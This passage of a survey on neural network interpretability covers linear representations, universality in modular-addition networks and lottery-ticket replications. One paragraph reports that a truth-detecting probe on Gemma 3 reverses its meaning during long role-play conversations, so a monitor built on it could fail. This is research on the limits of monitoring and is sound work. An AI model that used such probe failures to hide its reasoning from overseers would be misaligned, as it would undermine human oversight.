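We change the middle symbol from A to B by adding 0.4 × (B − A) = (−0.4, 0.4) to the original state. The result, (0, 1.56), decodes to B-B-B.

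The factor has to be below 0.5. At 0.4, the weights of the later symbols add up to less than 0.67, so they cannot outweigh the current symbol, which has a weight of 1. At 0.6, the sequence A-B-B-B would give B a weight of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 ≈ 1.18, and the network would wrongly output B first. Numerical precision also limits the sequence length, since a ninth symbol would have a weight of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007.

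The example also shows why a linear probe fails. For sequences of three symbols, the two numbers always add up to 1.56, so the eight possible sequences lie on a straight line, in alphabetical order from A-A-A to B-B-B. A linear probe choosing between A and B can cut this line only once. A cut halfway along separates the sequences correctly by their first symbol. But the second symbol runs A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B along the line, so the best single cut gets only six of the eight right.

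### How the onion code breaks the definition

In this code, the arrow (1, 0) means "A comes first", and the same arrow at 0.4 times the length means "A comes second". This conflicts with intensity as scaling, under which the shorter arrow should mean the same thing less strongly, because the change in length represents a change in A's position. Composition as addition still holds, since the state is still a sum with one term per symbol.

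Any representation counts as linear if the features can be chosen freely, because any list of activations is a sum of amounts along the axes. Someone could defend the hypothesis this way by choosing "the amount of A" and "the amount of B" as the features, which are 0.4 and 1.16 in the example. But finding the second symbol would still require a non-linear calculation on those amounts to recover the order.

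The evidence that trained networks use this code is good but imperfect. The onion intervention also scored 0.94 in the largest networks, which do have a linear subspace for each position, so its success alone does not show that a representation is non-linear. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because each number in the hidden state has its own scale, which lets the intervention imitate gates that shut at different times. The separate scales also mean that a symbol's direction may shift somewhat between positions in the trained networks, whereas in the example it stays the same.

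The argument therefore depends on the linear methods failing in small networks, but the search for subspaces might work badly at that size. To check this, the researchers trained networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating, and so could not peel. At size 64, these networks solved the task and the intervention on pairs scored 0.95, so the search can evidently find linear subspaces in a hidden state that small if they exist. The check provides little evidence at size 48, because the networks without feedback did not learn the task well and no intervention scored above 0.24.

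The probe results support the same conclusion. In the original networks of size 64, a linear probe recovered about 1 percent of the sequences and a small non-linear network recovered 4 percent. A probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time recovered 97 percent.

Csordás and colleagues explain the onion code by a lack of room. They point out that 30 symbols in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions in a space of 64 dimensions, whereas an onion code needs only 30. The networks without feedback cast some doubt on this explanation, because they were the same size and managed with linear pairs. Garg and colleagues also show that, in theory, the number of features a network can both store and read linearly can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Lack of room is therefore at most part of the reason. Feedback also matters, because it lets the network remove each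 symbol after producing it.

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their case is special. An onion code suits a sequence that the network recalls in order or in reverse, but it gives no direct access to, say, the fifth symbol. They studied only GRUs, and only the small ones depended on the code. They suspect that something similar could arise in other architectures but did not test it. These limits matter when applying the result to language models, but the result still contradicts a claim about all networks, because such a claim includes small GRUs.

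### Exceptions in larger models

By September 2026, a survey by Lee and colleagues listed several more exceptions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three language models with six to eight billion weights represent numbers along a spiral when adding them. Lei and Cooper found spirals in how the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 represents the periodic table. Walker and colleagues described representations in an image model and in GPT-2 Large that depend on closeness to certain central points. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence that refusal and truthfulness need several dimensions, but it also calls the approximately linear representation of many high-level properties a central finding of the field.

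Spirals and multidimensional refusal are mainly further evidence against the claim that features are one-dimensional. A spiral, like a circle, can lie in a small linear subspace, so its shape alone doesn't show that features fail to add and scale. The survey lists no onion code in a language model.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of problem in Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers asked the model yes-or-no questions about basic science and trained a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a few examples of reversed answers, the probe classified false answers as true. The probe may have learned only which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers added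 opposite-day examples to its training data. They then found a direction that tracked the truth in both settings.

They then replayed a conversation in which an AI model discusses its own consciousness. The direction still separated true and false answers about basic science, but on questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the answers switched sides. A role-play about the spiritual power of chakras had the same effect. Adding the direction to the activations also had very different effects at different points in a conversation.

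This refutes the common assumption that a direction, once identified, keeps its meaning in every context, but it doesn't show that the model stores truth non-linearly. A researcher who monitored the model with this probe might find that it worked on isolated questions and then gave reversed answers in a long conversation.

### A claim that can fail

Almost none of these exceptions contradicts the weak form, the claim that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that its defenders can always reply that the exception "wasn't one of the *some* features", and they doubt that a claim that can always be defended this way should be called a hypothesis. The existence of some linear features is also hardly disputed, since researchers have found many directions that predict and change a model's behaviour. The problem arises when someone cites the weak form as a reason to expect another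 feature, in another model, to be linear too.

Lee and colleagues propose to make the claim about one feature at a time. The researcher fixes a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. The feature is linearly represented there if some table of weights W and some list of constants b satisfy

average error of (W × activations + b) ≤ ε,

where the error measures the distance from the feature's correct value and ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. A separate condition covers use. The model uses the representation if a specified intervention on it changes the output in the way that the corresponding change in the feature should.

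Each of the four items can change the verdict. A feature in a network trained on the board game Othello, for example, looked non-linear until researchers described it differently. The location matters because the mathematical arguments for linear representations mostly concern a model's last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. The dataset matters too. In Gemma 3, the same direction passed on isolated questions but failed on questions about the conversation.

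The survey counts the circles as counterexamples to the strong form, but they pass the survey's new test. Engels and colleagues located each circle with a linear map from the activations to points on a circle, which is what the formula requires. A linear calculation can also identify the day. If we give each day its own arrow on the circle, Tuesday's activations score 1 on Tuesday's arrow, 0.62 on Monday's and Wednesday's, and less on the others, so the correct day always scores highest.

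In the worked example, the onion code fails the test for the middle symbol but passes it for the first. So the new test and Olah's definition give the same results for the circles and the onion code, despite their quite different wording.

The restatement makes the hypothesis less general. A claim about verb tense in one layer of one model is easy to refute, but it predicts nothing about other models. To recover some generality, researchers need to know under what conditions linear representations form.

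### Frequency as a boundary condition

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for such a condition in the training data. They studied 24 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they used eight examples to fit one linear map from the activations for the subject (Miles Davis) to those for the answer (trumpet). They then used the map to edit the subject's activations so that the model would give a different answer, such as guitar. They measured how linear each relation was mainly by the share of edits that succeeded.

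The training data for all three models, two OLMo models and GPT-J, is public, so the researchers could count how often each subject and its answer occur together. In the OLMo models, this count had a correlation of 0.82 with the success of the edits, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone. On average, more than 90 percent of edits succeeded once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo model. The researchers also had copies of the OLMo models saved at different stages of training, and in these it made little difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late.

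The relation between stars and their constellations stood out among those below the threshold. Stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average, yet the larger OLMo model could name a star's constellation 84 percent of the time. Only 44 percent of the edits worked, however. The model clearly has this knowledge in some form that a single linear map does not capture well. Merullo and colleagues do not know what that form is, and a better linear map might still exist.

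Their result is more useful than another isolated exception because it can be used to predict where exceptions will occur. They report that linear maps form consistently above the threshold but can also form below it, so several frequent relations without a good map would count against their result, but a rare relation with one would not. The evidence is still thin. It comes from three models and is a correlation, so some other property of common facts might be responsible. The threshold is also for maps between two sets of activations, and may not apply to the directions of single features.

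### The verdict on each version

| Version of the claim | Strongest evidence against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature is one direction, in all networks | Circles and onion codes | Refuted |
| Every feature is one direction, in language models | Circles that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use | Refuted |
| All features add and scale, in all networks | Onion codes in GRUs of size 64 | Refuted |
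| All features add and scale, in large language models | No case as clear as the onion code | Open |
| A direction keeps its meaning in every context | Reversed truth directions in Gemma 3 | Refuted |
| Some features are directions | None | True, but it predicts little |
| A given feature is linear in a given model, location and dataset | Depends on the case | True of weekdays in Mistral 7B, false of later symbols in small GRUs |

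The open question in the table matters most for work on current models, and many researchers already expect a negative answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for language models built on the transformer, the standard architecture. But that version of the claim requires features to be linear, universal, scalable and separate from one another, so failing any one of these requirements would make it false. The paper also gives reasons to expect many linear features. Most steps inside a network are linear, and transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, which favours storing information in directions rather than lengths.

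In November 2026 Barez and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is best seen as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not as a universal law. This fits the evidence, but it doesn't specify the settings. Lee and colleagues sorted dozens of papers by how the papers use the hypothesis, and classed only one, by Merullo and colleagues, as an empirical study of when it holds.

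## Did networks that add numbers differently refute universality?

The strong form of universality, that similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, failed before anyone reported two ways of adding. Networks that differ only in their random initial weights learn different features on tasks like modular addition. The longer dispute is about the weak form, that networks share underlying principles. Some researchers found networks that seemed to add by a second method, and others later argued that it was the same method. Both sides had to decide how different two computations can be and still count as the same algorithm.

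### The Clock

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The transformer learns an embedding for each number, a list of values that represents the number inside the network. These embeddings place the numbers around circles. The network then combines the positions of the two inputs to find the position of the answer. Zhong and colleagues later called this method the Clock.

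On a clock face one can simply add the angles, but the network works with coordinates, and it has to multiply them to get the same effect. With 12 numbers, 8 is at 240 degrees and has the coordinates (cos 240°, sin 240°) = (−0.5, −0.87). The number 6 is at 180 degrees and has the coordinates (−1, 0). The rules for the cosine and sine of a sum give

cos(240° + 180°) = cos 240° × cos 180° − sin 240° × sin 180° = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

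sin(240° + 180°) = sin 240° × cos 180° + cos 240° × sin 180° = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(60° − 30° × c). The score is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and lower for the rest.

With 113 numbers in order around one circle, the correct answer's neighbours would score 0.998, barely below the correct answer's score of 1. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, each with its own frequency. On the circle with frequency 41, counting up by 1 moves 41 places around, so the correct answer's neighbours score only −0.65. Some other wrong answers score almost 1 on that circle, but only the correct answer scores highly on all five. A sum of these five scores explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. Deleting all the other frequencies slightly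 improved the network's performance.

### One algorithm for every group

Addition modulo 113 is a group, which is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards are another group, since one shuffle followed by another is itself a shuffle. A representation assigns each member of a group a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, with one set of rotations for each frequency. Every finite group has a limited number of basic representations, and all the others are built from these.

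Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use this mathematics for every group. On their account, a network turns the two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. The Clock is the special case in which the matrices are rotations. The team trained two architectures on seven groups, four times each, and reported that every network used this algorithm.

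But the networks did not all use the same representations. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on shuffles of five cards, changing only the initial weights. Most learned two representations, usually the same two, but some learned different ones or more than two. The researchers concluded that the weak form of universality held for these tasks and the strong form did not. Their weak form was fairly demanding, since it required every network to use parts from a known list and combine them in the same way.

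### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of network on addition modulo 59. They differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that mixes information from different positions in the input. In a standard transformer, both the proportions of the mix and the information being mixed depend on the inputs, so attention can produce the products that the Clock needs. In the second kind of network, the proportions were constant, so attention could only add the two embeddings together. Networks of this second kind still learned the task perfectly.

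Zhong and colleagues called the method the Pizza. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the network adds the arrows for 8 and 6, (−0.5, −0.87) + (−1, 0) = (−1.5, −0.87). The result has a length of 1.73 and points to 210 degrees, halfway between the inputs. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60, the position of 2. The sum 1 + 1 has the same answer, but its arrows add up to an arrow pointing the opposite way, to 30 degrees. Doubling that angle also gives 60. The summed arrows for all pairs with the same answer end on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers cut the disc into slices.

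A network can roughly double an angle with absolute values, each of which takes two ReLUs. If the summed arrow is (x, y), it calculates

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 8 + 6, these are about 0.63 and 1.2, which give an arrow pointing to about 63 degrees, closest to the position of 2. According to Zhong and colleagues, the circuits in trained networks are similar but more complicated.

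The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle, because their arrows cancel. The summed arrow has length 2 × |cos(half the angle between the inputs)|, which is 1.73 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0 for inputs 180 degrees apart. The Clock's arrow always has length 1.

| Sum (mod 12) | Answer | Clock's arrow | Pizza's summed arrow | Pizza's angle after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
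| 8 + 6 | 2 | 60° | 210°, length 1.73 | 60° |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 60° | 30°, length 2 | 60° |
| 9 + 5 | 2 | 60° | 210°, length 1 | 60° |
| 8 + 2 | 10 | 300° | Length 0 | None |
| 7 + 1 | 8 | 240° | Length 0 | None |

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the worst pairs leave an arrow only 0.05 long. The remedy is to use several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a constant-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. With three circles it reached 91.4 percent, while a standard network reached 100 percent.

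"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measurements to tell the methods apart. The first is 0 if the score of the correct answer depends only on the distance between the inputs, and 1 if the distance makes no difference. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. The second, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of slightly changing each input's embedding. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the effects should be the same. They were 99 percent alike in the constant-attention network and 33 percent alike in the standard one.

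Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention partway between the two kinds. Those with mostly standard attention looked like Clocks and those with mostly constant attention looked like Pizzas, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed more standard attention to look like Clocks. The exception therefore covered a range of ordinary-looking settings, not just one odd training run.

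Most of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, had clearly circular embeddings. The others also reached full accuracy, with embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left them for later study.

### Cosets in shuffled cards

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) challenged the claim about all groups on different grounds in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They repeated Chughtai and colleagues' experiments on shuffles of five and six cards, using the same architecture, and concluded that the networks did not multiply matrices.

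Suppose a neuron has to detect whether the first of five cards ends up last after two shuffles. The first shuffle moves this card to one of the five positions, and the second shuffle moves whichever card is in a particular position to the end. The first card ends up last exactly when those two positions are the same. A neuron can check this if the five positions have the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. It takes the value of the position the first shuffle moves the card to and subtracts the value of the position from which the second shuffle fills the last place. A result of 0 means the positions match. If the first shuffle moves the card to the third position and the second moves the fourth card to the end, the result is 0 − 2 = −2, so the first card doesn't end up last. ReLU would turn −2 into 0 and hide the mismatch, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed.

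There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and together the answers identify the shuffle. The shuffles that leave the first card in place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another such shuffle. The shuffles that send the first card to, for example, the third position form a coset of that subgroup. The neuron in the example responds the same way to all shuffles in a coset, so Stander and colleagues called the mechanism a coset circuit.

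The researchers trained 128 networks on five cards and removed every neuron that did not show this pattern. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 networks and fell to 99 and 98 percent in the other two. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which makes negative results count as much as positive ones. This reduced the networks' error, as expected if the neurons test whether something is zero.

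Stander and colleagues could not reproduce the evidence for matrix multiplication, except in the simple case where each matrix is a single number that records whether a shuffle is odd or even. They showed that most of the other evidence fitted coset circuits equally well. For example, a network that counts the cosets two shuffles share produces scores that correlate with those of Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm.

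This dispute was about how to explain the same kind of network, not about one network behaving differently from others. If Stander and colleagues were right, the networks trained on shuffles could still be much alike, but Chughtai and colleagues would have been wrong about what those networks had in common.

### Two partial descriptions

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both teams had seen part of the mechanism. For example, three cards can be represented by three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Every shuffle of the cards then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the arrows onto one another. A neuron that measures where one arrow lands has the property Chughtai and colleagues noticed, because the rotation or reflection is a matrix from a representation. It also has the property Stander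 and colleagues noticed, because it responds the same way to all shuffles that send that card to the same place. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one of its inputs has both properties exactly when it comes from a set of arrows like this.

Their account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learned one of the representations for five cards much more often than another, even though both use matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues calculated that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one, so part of the variation between networks follows a rule.

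Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by turning it into a computer program that examines a network's weights and proves a minimum accuracy without trying every input. If an explanation leaves out too much, its program cannot prove a useful minimum. For 45 of 100 networks trained on five cards, the program based on the new account proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. For roughly half, it proved no useful minimum, and the program based on the coset account proved none for any network. Wu and colleagues warn that such a failure is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may make poor use of it.

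In many of the failed cases, though, Wu and colleagues found that the network really did deviate from their account. Some of these networks also had a higher error and a larger weight norm than the rest, which suggests that training had got stuck in a poor solution. That gives a defender of the account an independent reason to treat them as abnormal. But about half the networks is a lot to dismiss as abnormal, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only the other half.

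### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The next attempt to unify the results, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, covered both the Clock and the Pizza. It started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, because 12 = 3 × 4, 8 + 6 modulo 12 can be worked out from remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. Dividing 8 and 6 by 3 leaves 2 and 0, which add up to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing them by 4 leaves 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is in both sets, so the answer is 2. Each set is a coset, which links this method to the one Stander and colleagues found for shuffles.

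A prime modulus such as 59 does not split in this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. A neuron tied to one circle favours the answers in one stretch of it. Circles with other frequencies have the numbers in a different order, so their neurons favour different sets. The correct answer gets the most support overall.

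This account makes predictions about how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network has m randomly chosen frequencies and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the correct answer's score leads every other score by more than a fraction δ of the maximum. Here n is the modulus and ln is the natural logarithm. For a lead of a quarter of the maximum with 90 percent probability, eight frequencies are enough for 59 numbers, and 14 are enough for 5,900. In trained networks the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers also trained networks with the modulus 66, which has several factors, and these favoured the frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

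The prediction does not apply to networks with only one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which use every available frequency, a number equal to about half the modulus. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, with modulus 23, that used all 11 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why learned embeddings or extra layers reduce the number of frequencies so much.

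They accepted that the Clock and the Pizza are different circuits, but compared them to two programs that run the same search procedure and store their data differently. On this view, the difference Zhong and colleagues found in how networks add is real, but universality holds at a higher level.

### The same disc in both networks

In December 2025, several of the same researchers made the stronger claim that the supposed Clock networks had been using the Pizza's disc all along (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*).

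They looked at what the neurons receive just after attention. For a circle on which the two inputs have the angles A and B, a typical neuron receives

cos(A + s) + cos(B + t),

where s and t are shifts that the neuron has learned. If s and t are equal, this can be rewritten as

(cos A + cos B) × cos s − (sin A + sin B) × sin s.

The inputs now appear only in cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B, the coordinates of the Pizza's summed arrow. So if every neuron has equal shifts, what the neurons receive depends only on a point in a disc. If the shifts are unrelated, it depends on the coordinates of both arrows separately, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for each number. Neither case gives the Clock, in which attention would already have produced cos(A + B) and sin(A + B), so the points would lie on a single circle.

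Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined the neurons for one frequency in each. In both networks, two directions in activation space accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation, and the points formed the same disc.

They then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most strongly, since this depends on the neuron's shifts. The distributions for networks with standard and constant attention differed by about 0.03 on a statistical measure. Both differed by 0.17 to 0.20 from the distribution for networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of mixed together. In those networks, which had no attention, four directions each accounted for about a quarter of the variation, and the points formed a torus.

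Adding the two arrows' coordinates turns the torus into the disc, so the disc is a flattened torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that Zhong and colleagues' networks were no longer a counterexample, and suggested that universality might mean networks learn either one shared shape or a linear projection of it.

### A discovery and a looser definition

The disc in the Clock network is a discovery, because the measurement could have shown a circle, and it did show a torus in the other networks. A difference in training can't explain the result, because the researchers used one of the original networks. The result also fits Nanda and colleagues' earlier finding of the cosine and sine of the summed angle in the neurons' outputs, since a network that adds the arrows and then doubles the angle would produce those too.

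It is less certain that the two networks work the same way throughout. Gradient symmetricity still clearly separates the two kinds of attention, with a distance of 0.77 on the same statistical measure, although some networks overlap. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some neurons in standard-attention networks receive a product term like the Clock's alongside the sum, and they describe attention in these networks as a weak nonlinear layer.

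One of Zhong and colleagues' results is especially hard to explain if the standard network is a pure Pizza. When they left each network with a single circle, the constant-attention network failed completely on pairs of inputs certain distances apart, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. If both networks used only the disc, both should have had trouble with nearly opposite inputs. Perhaps the product term helps with those inputs. It could still account for less than 1 percent of the variation, since few pairs are nearly opposite. One could test this by removing everything outside the disc. If the standard network then started to fail on nearly opposite pairs, the Clock would be a partly correct account of how it works.

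The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is a different kind of defence of universality. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. Both a true Clock and a true Pizza would therefore satisfy it. The theorem can't show that Zhong and colleagues were mistaken, and it removes their counterexample only by defining "the same algorithm" more abstractly. The claim still has empirical content, because it makes predictions about the number of frequencies that could have failed.

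The proposal about one shape and its projections falls between the two. It is permissive, since flattening a torus onto a line would also count as a projection, but it rules out the Clock's circle because no linear projection can produce the products that the circle requires.

Zhong and colleagues used yet another standard, defining the Pizza by a pattern in the outputs, weaker scores for inputs that are far apart, rather than by the circuit that produces it. Their two networks still differ by that definition, scoring 0.17 and 0.85 on the first measurement, but are the same when compared by the shape of what the neurons receive. The two papers give conflicting accounts of what attention does, but part of the disagreement about universality is only over which comparison to make.

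A definition of sameness is more useful if it helps researchers predict what will carry over from one network to another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes one such definition, under which two networks have the same features if some rotation of activation space aligns them. It predicts that, after this rotation, tools that work on activations will transfer better between networks than tools that work on weights. In modular addition, someone who has studied one network can expect another of the same kind to have wave-shaped neurons and probably a disc, but cannot expect it to use the same frequencies.

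The frequencies may at least be predictable. He et al. studied networks that add the embeddings before any neuron sees them, and found the Pizza's doubling in their weights. They proved, for a simplified version, that several frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the one that starts strongest and best aligned with the output grows fastest and dominates. The strong form of universality is still false, but the differences between such networks follow from their initial weights. For groups in general, *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists which representations a network will learn, and how often, as an open problem.

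Research from 2026 has not settled on one interpretation of the dispute. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites the Pizza as proof that a task can have several algorithmic solutions, but it also reports that the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem unifies all known algorithms for addition. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) cites Chughtai, Stander and Wu together as evidence that representation theory is a useful language for such circuits, a claim that holds regardless of which of the three described the circuits best.

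### What would still count against universality

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. One ordinarily trained network whose neurons received the Clock's circle would refute that claim. The paper also makes a weaker claim, that the conditions for a disc or torus hold with overwhelming probability, and refuting it would take many such networks.

The strongest evidence against the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem would be a network that needs neurons without wave-shaped responses to add correctly. The obvious place to look is among the many networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside because their embeddings were not circular. Some of these may still fit the theory, since plotting waves of different frequencies against each other produces complicated curves. Embeddings that form a line look harder to explain. The theory would also be weakened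 if the number of frequencies in networks with learned embeddings grew in proportion to the modulus.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks will use coset circuits, or approximate versions of them, for all groups. They tested this only on modular addition and rely on Stander and colleagues for shuffles, so the conjecture remains open for other groups. To test it on those, researchers must first define which members of a group count as close to each other. If they choose that definition after seeing what a network has learned, they will be able to find approximate cosets in almost any network.

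## What did the failures to replicate show about the lottery ticket hypothesis?

Within a year of the first paper on the lottery ticket hypothesis, other researchers had tried the paper's search method on larger networks and failed to find winning tickets. These failures are a different kind of evidence from a network that seems to add by another method, because the hypothesis is that winning tickets exist, not that a particular method will find them. The failures were stronger evidence against the original explanation of why winning tickets succeed than against the hypothesis itself.

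### The claim of 2018

Frankle and Carbin stated the hypothesis formally. Suppose a dense network starts with random weights θ₀. After j steps of training it reaches its lowest error on a set of held-out examples, and its test accuracy at that point is a. A mask m is a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete, and m ⊙ θ₀ stands for the starting weights with the deleted ones set to zero. The hypothesis is that some mask exists for which the smaller network, trained from m ⊙ θ₀, reaches its own lowest error after j′ steps with accuracy a′, where

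j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|.

The last condition means that the mask keeps far fewer weights than the network has. Without it, the hypothesis would be trivially true, because a mask that keeps every weight would satisfy the other conditions. The condition sets no numerical limit, so it is unclear how small a ticket has to be.

The hypothesis makes this "all-and-some" claim about every dense, randomly initialized feed-forward network, but the evidence came from a handful of architectures and two datasets of small images.

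Besides claiming that winning tickets exist, Frankle and Carbin attributed a ticket's success to its particular starting weights. They also conjectured that ordinary training works by finding and training a well-initialized subnetwork, but said they had not tested this.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

The search method, iterative magnitude pruning, has five steps:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
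2. Train the network.
3. Delete the 20 percent of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Set the surviving weights back to their saved values.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller network.

Suppose four weights start at 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.7, and training changes them to 1.1, −0.1, −0.9 and 0.2. Deleting the half with the smallest magnitudes after training removes the second and fourth weights. The other two return to their starting values, so the next round starts from 0.5, 0, 0.2 and 0. The fourth weight had the largest magnitude at the start, but the method deletes it because its magnitude was small after training. If each round instead deletes 20 percent of the remaining weights, 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5 percent, are left after 15 rounds.

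Frankle and Carbin first tried this on a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With 21 percent of its weights left, the network reached its lowest held-out error 38 percent sooner than the full network. Accuracy rose slightly at first as they deleted more weights, and fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6 percent remained.

The control networks kept each ticket's mask but started from fresh random weights. With 21 percent of the weights left, the tickets with their original weights learned 2.5 times as fast as the controls and were half a percentage point more accurate. Both had the same connections, so the starting weights made a difference on this task.

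### Fresh random weights do just as well

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) mostly studied structured pruning, which deletes whole channels or layers instead of single weights. The usual practice was to keep the trained values of the surviving weights and train a little more. Liu and colleagues found that one could instead train the smaller network from fresh random weights. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, a pruned version of the image classifier VGG-16 reached 93.4 percent accuracy with the inherited weights and 93.6 percent with fresh ones.

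That result doesn't contradict the lottery ticket hypothesis, which was based on experiments that deleted individual weights, so they also ran the lottery experiment. The original starting weights gave no advantage with structured pruning. When individual weights were deleted instead, whether the original starting weights helped depended on the learning rate. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 after deleting 80 percent of the weights in one round.

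| Network | Learning rate | Full network | Pruned, original starting weights | Pruned, fresh random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.76 | 93.74 | 93.72 |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.69 | 92.75 | 92.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.48 | 91.83 | 91.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.06 | 90.92 | 89.71 |

The original weights helped at the lower learning rate, but that rate also produces worse networks. The advantage disappeared at 0.1, the rate researchers normally use on this dataset. Fresh weights trained at 0.1 even outperformed the original weights trained at the lower rate.

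In the first row, the pruned VGG-16 matched the full network when trained from its original starting weights, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also did so from fresh weights. The experiment therefore supports the existence claim but counts against the explanation that came with it.

Frankle and Carbin replied that starting weights matter only once a network is small enough. On the similar VGG-19, they confirmed that fresh weights suffice after deleting up to 80 percent of the weights. When they used warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, they found winning tickets even after deleting 98.5 percent, and fresh weights did much worse at that size. Their reply seems to depend on warmup, since Liu and colleagues did not use it and saw no clear advantage for the original starting weights at a learning rate of 0.1, even after deleting 95 percent. On a second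 deep network, Frankle and Carbin could not find a winning ticket at 0.1 with or without warmup.

### Larger networks

Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, used much harder tasks. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a transformer to translate English into German. They deleted between 50 and 98 percent of the weights. For the transformer, they made five masks at each level and trained each one five times from its original starting weights. For ResNet-50, they used three masks and three runs. At every level, these subnetworks did worse than networks pruned gradually during training.

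Gale and colleagues described their results as "strong counterexamples", but their comparison with gradually pruned networks does not quite test the hypothesis, which requires a ticket to match the dense network. Later work compared subnetworks of ResNet-50 with the dense network and found that they fell 2.4 percentage points short. Gale and colleagues thought that model size and task difficulty probably caused the failures they saw, but they acknowledged that they could not try every training setting.

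### Random tickets

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, a third team (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the search contributed anything, using VGG-19 and ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with the usual learning rate of 0.1. In the first check, they chose the mask using images with scrambled pixels and labels, then trained the resulting subnetwork on the proper images. In the second, they kept the number of surviving weights in each layer but randomized their positions within the layer. Neither change lowered the accuracy, so only the number of weights kept in each layer seemed to matter.

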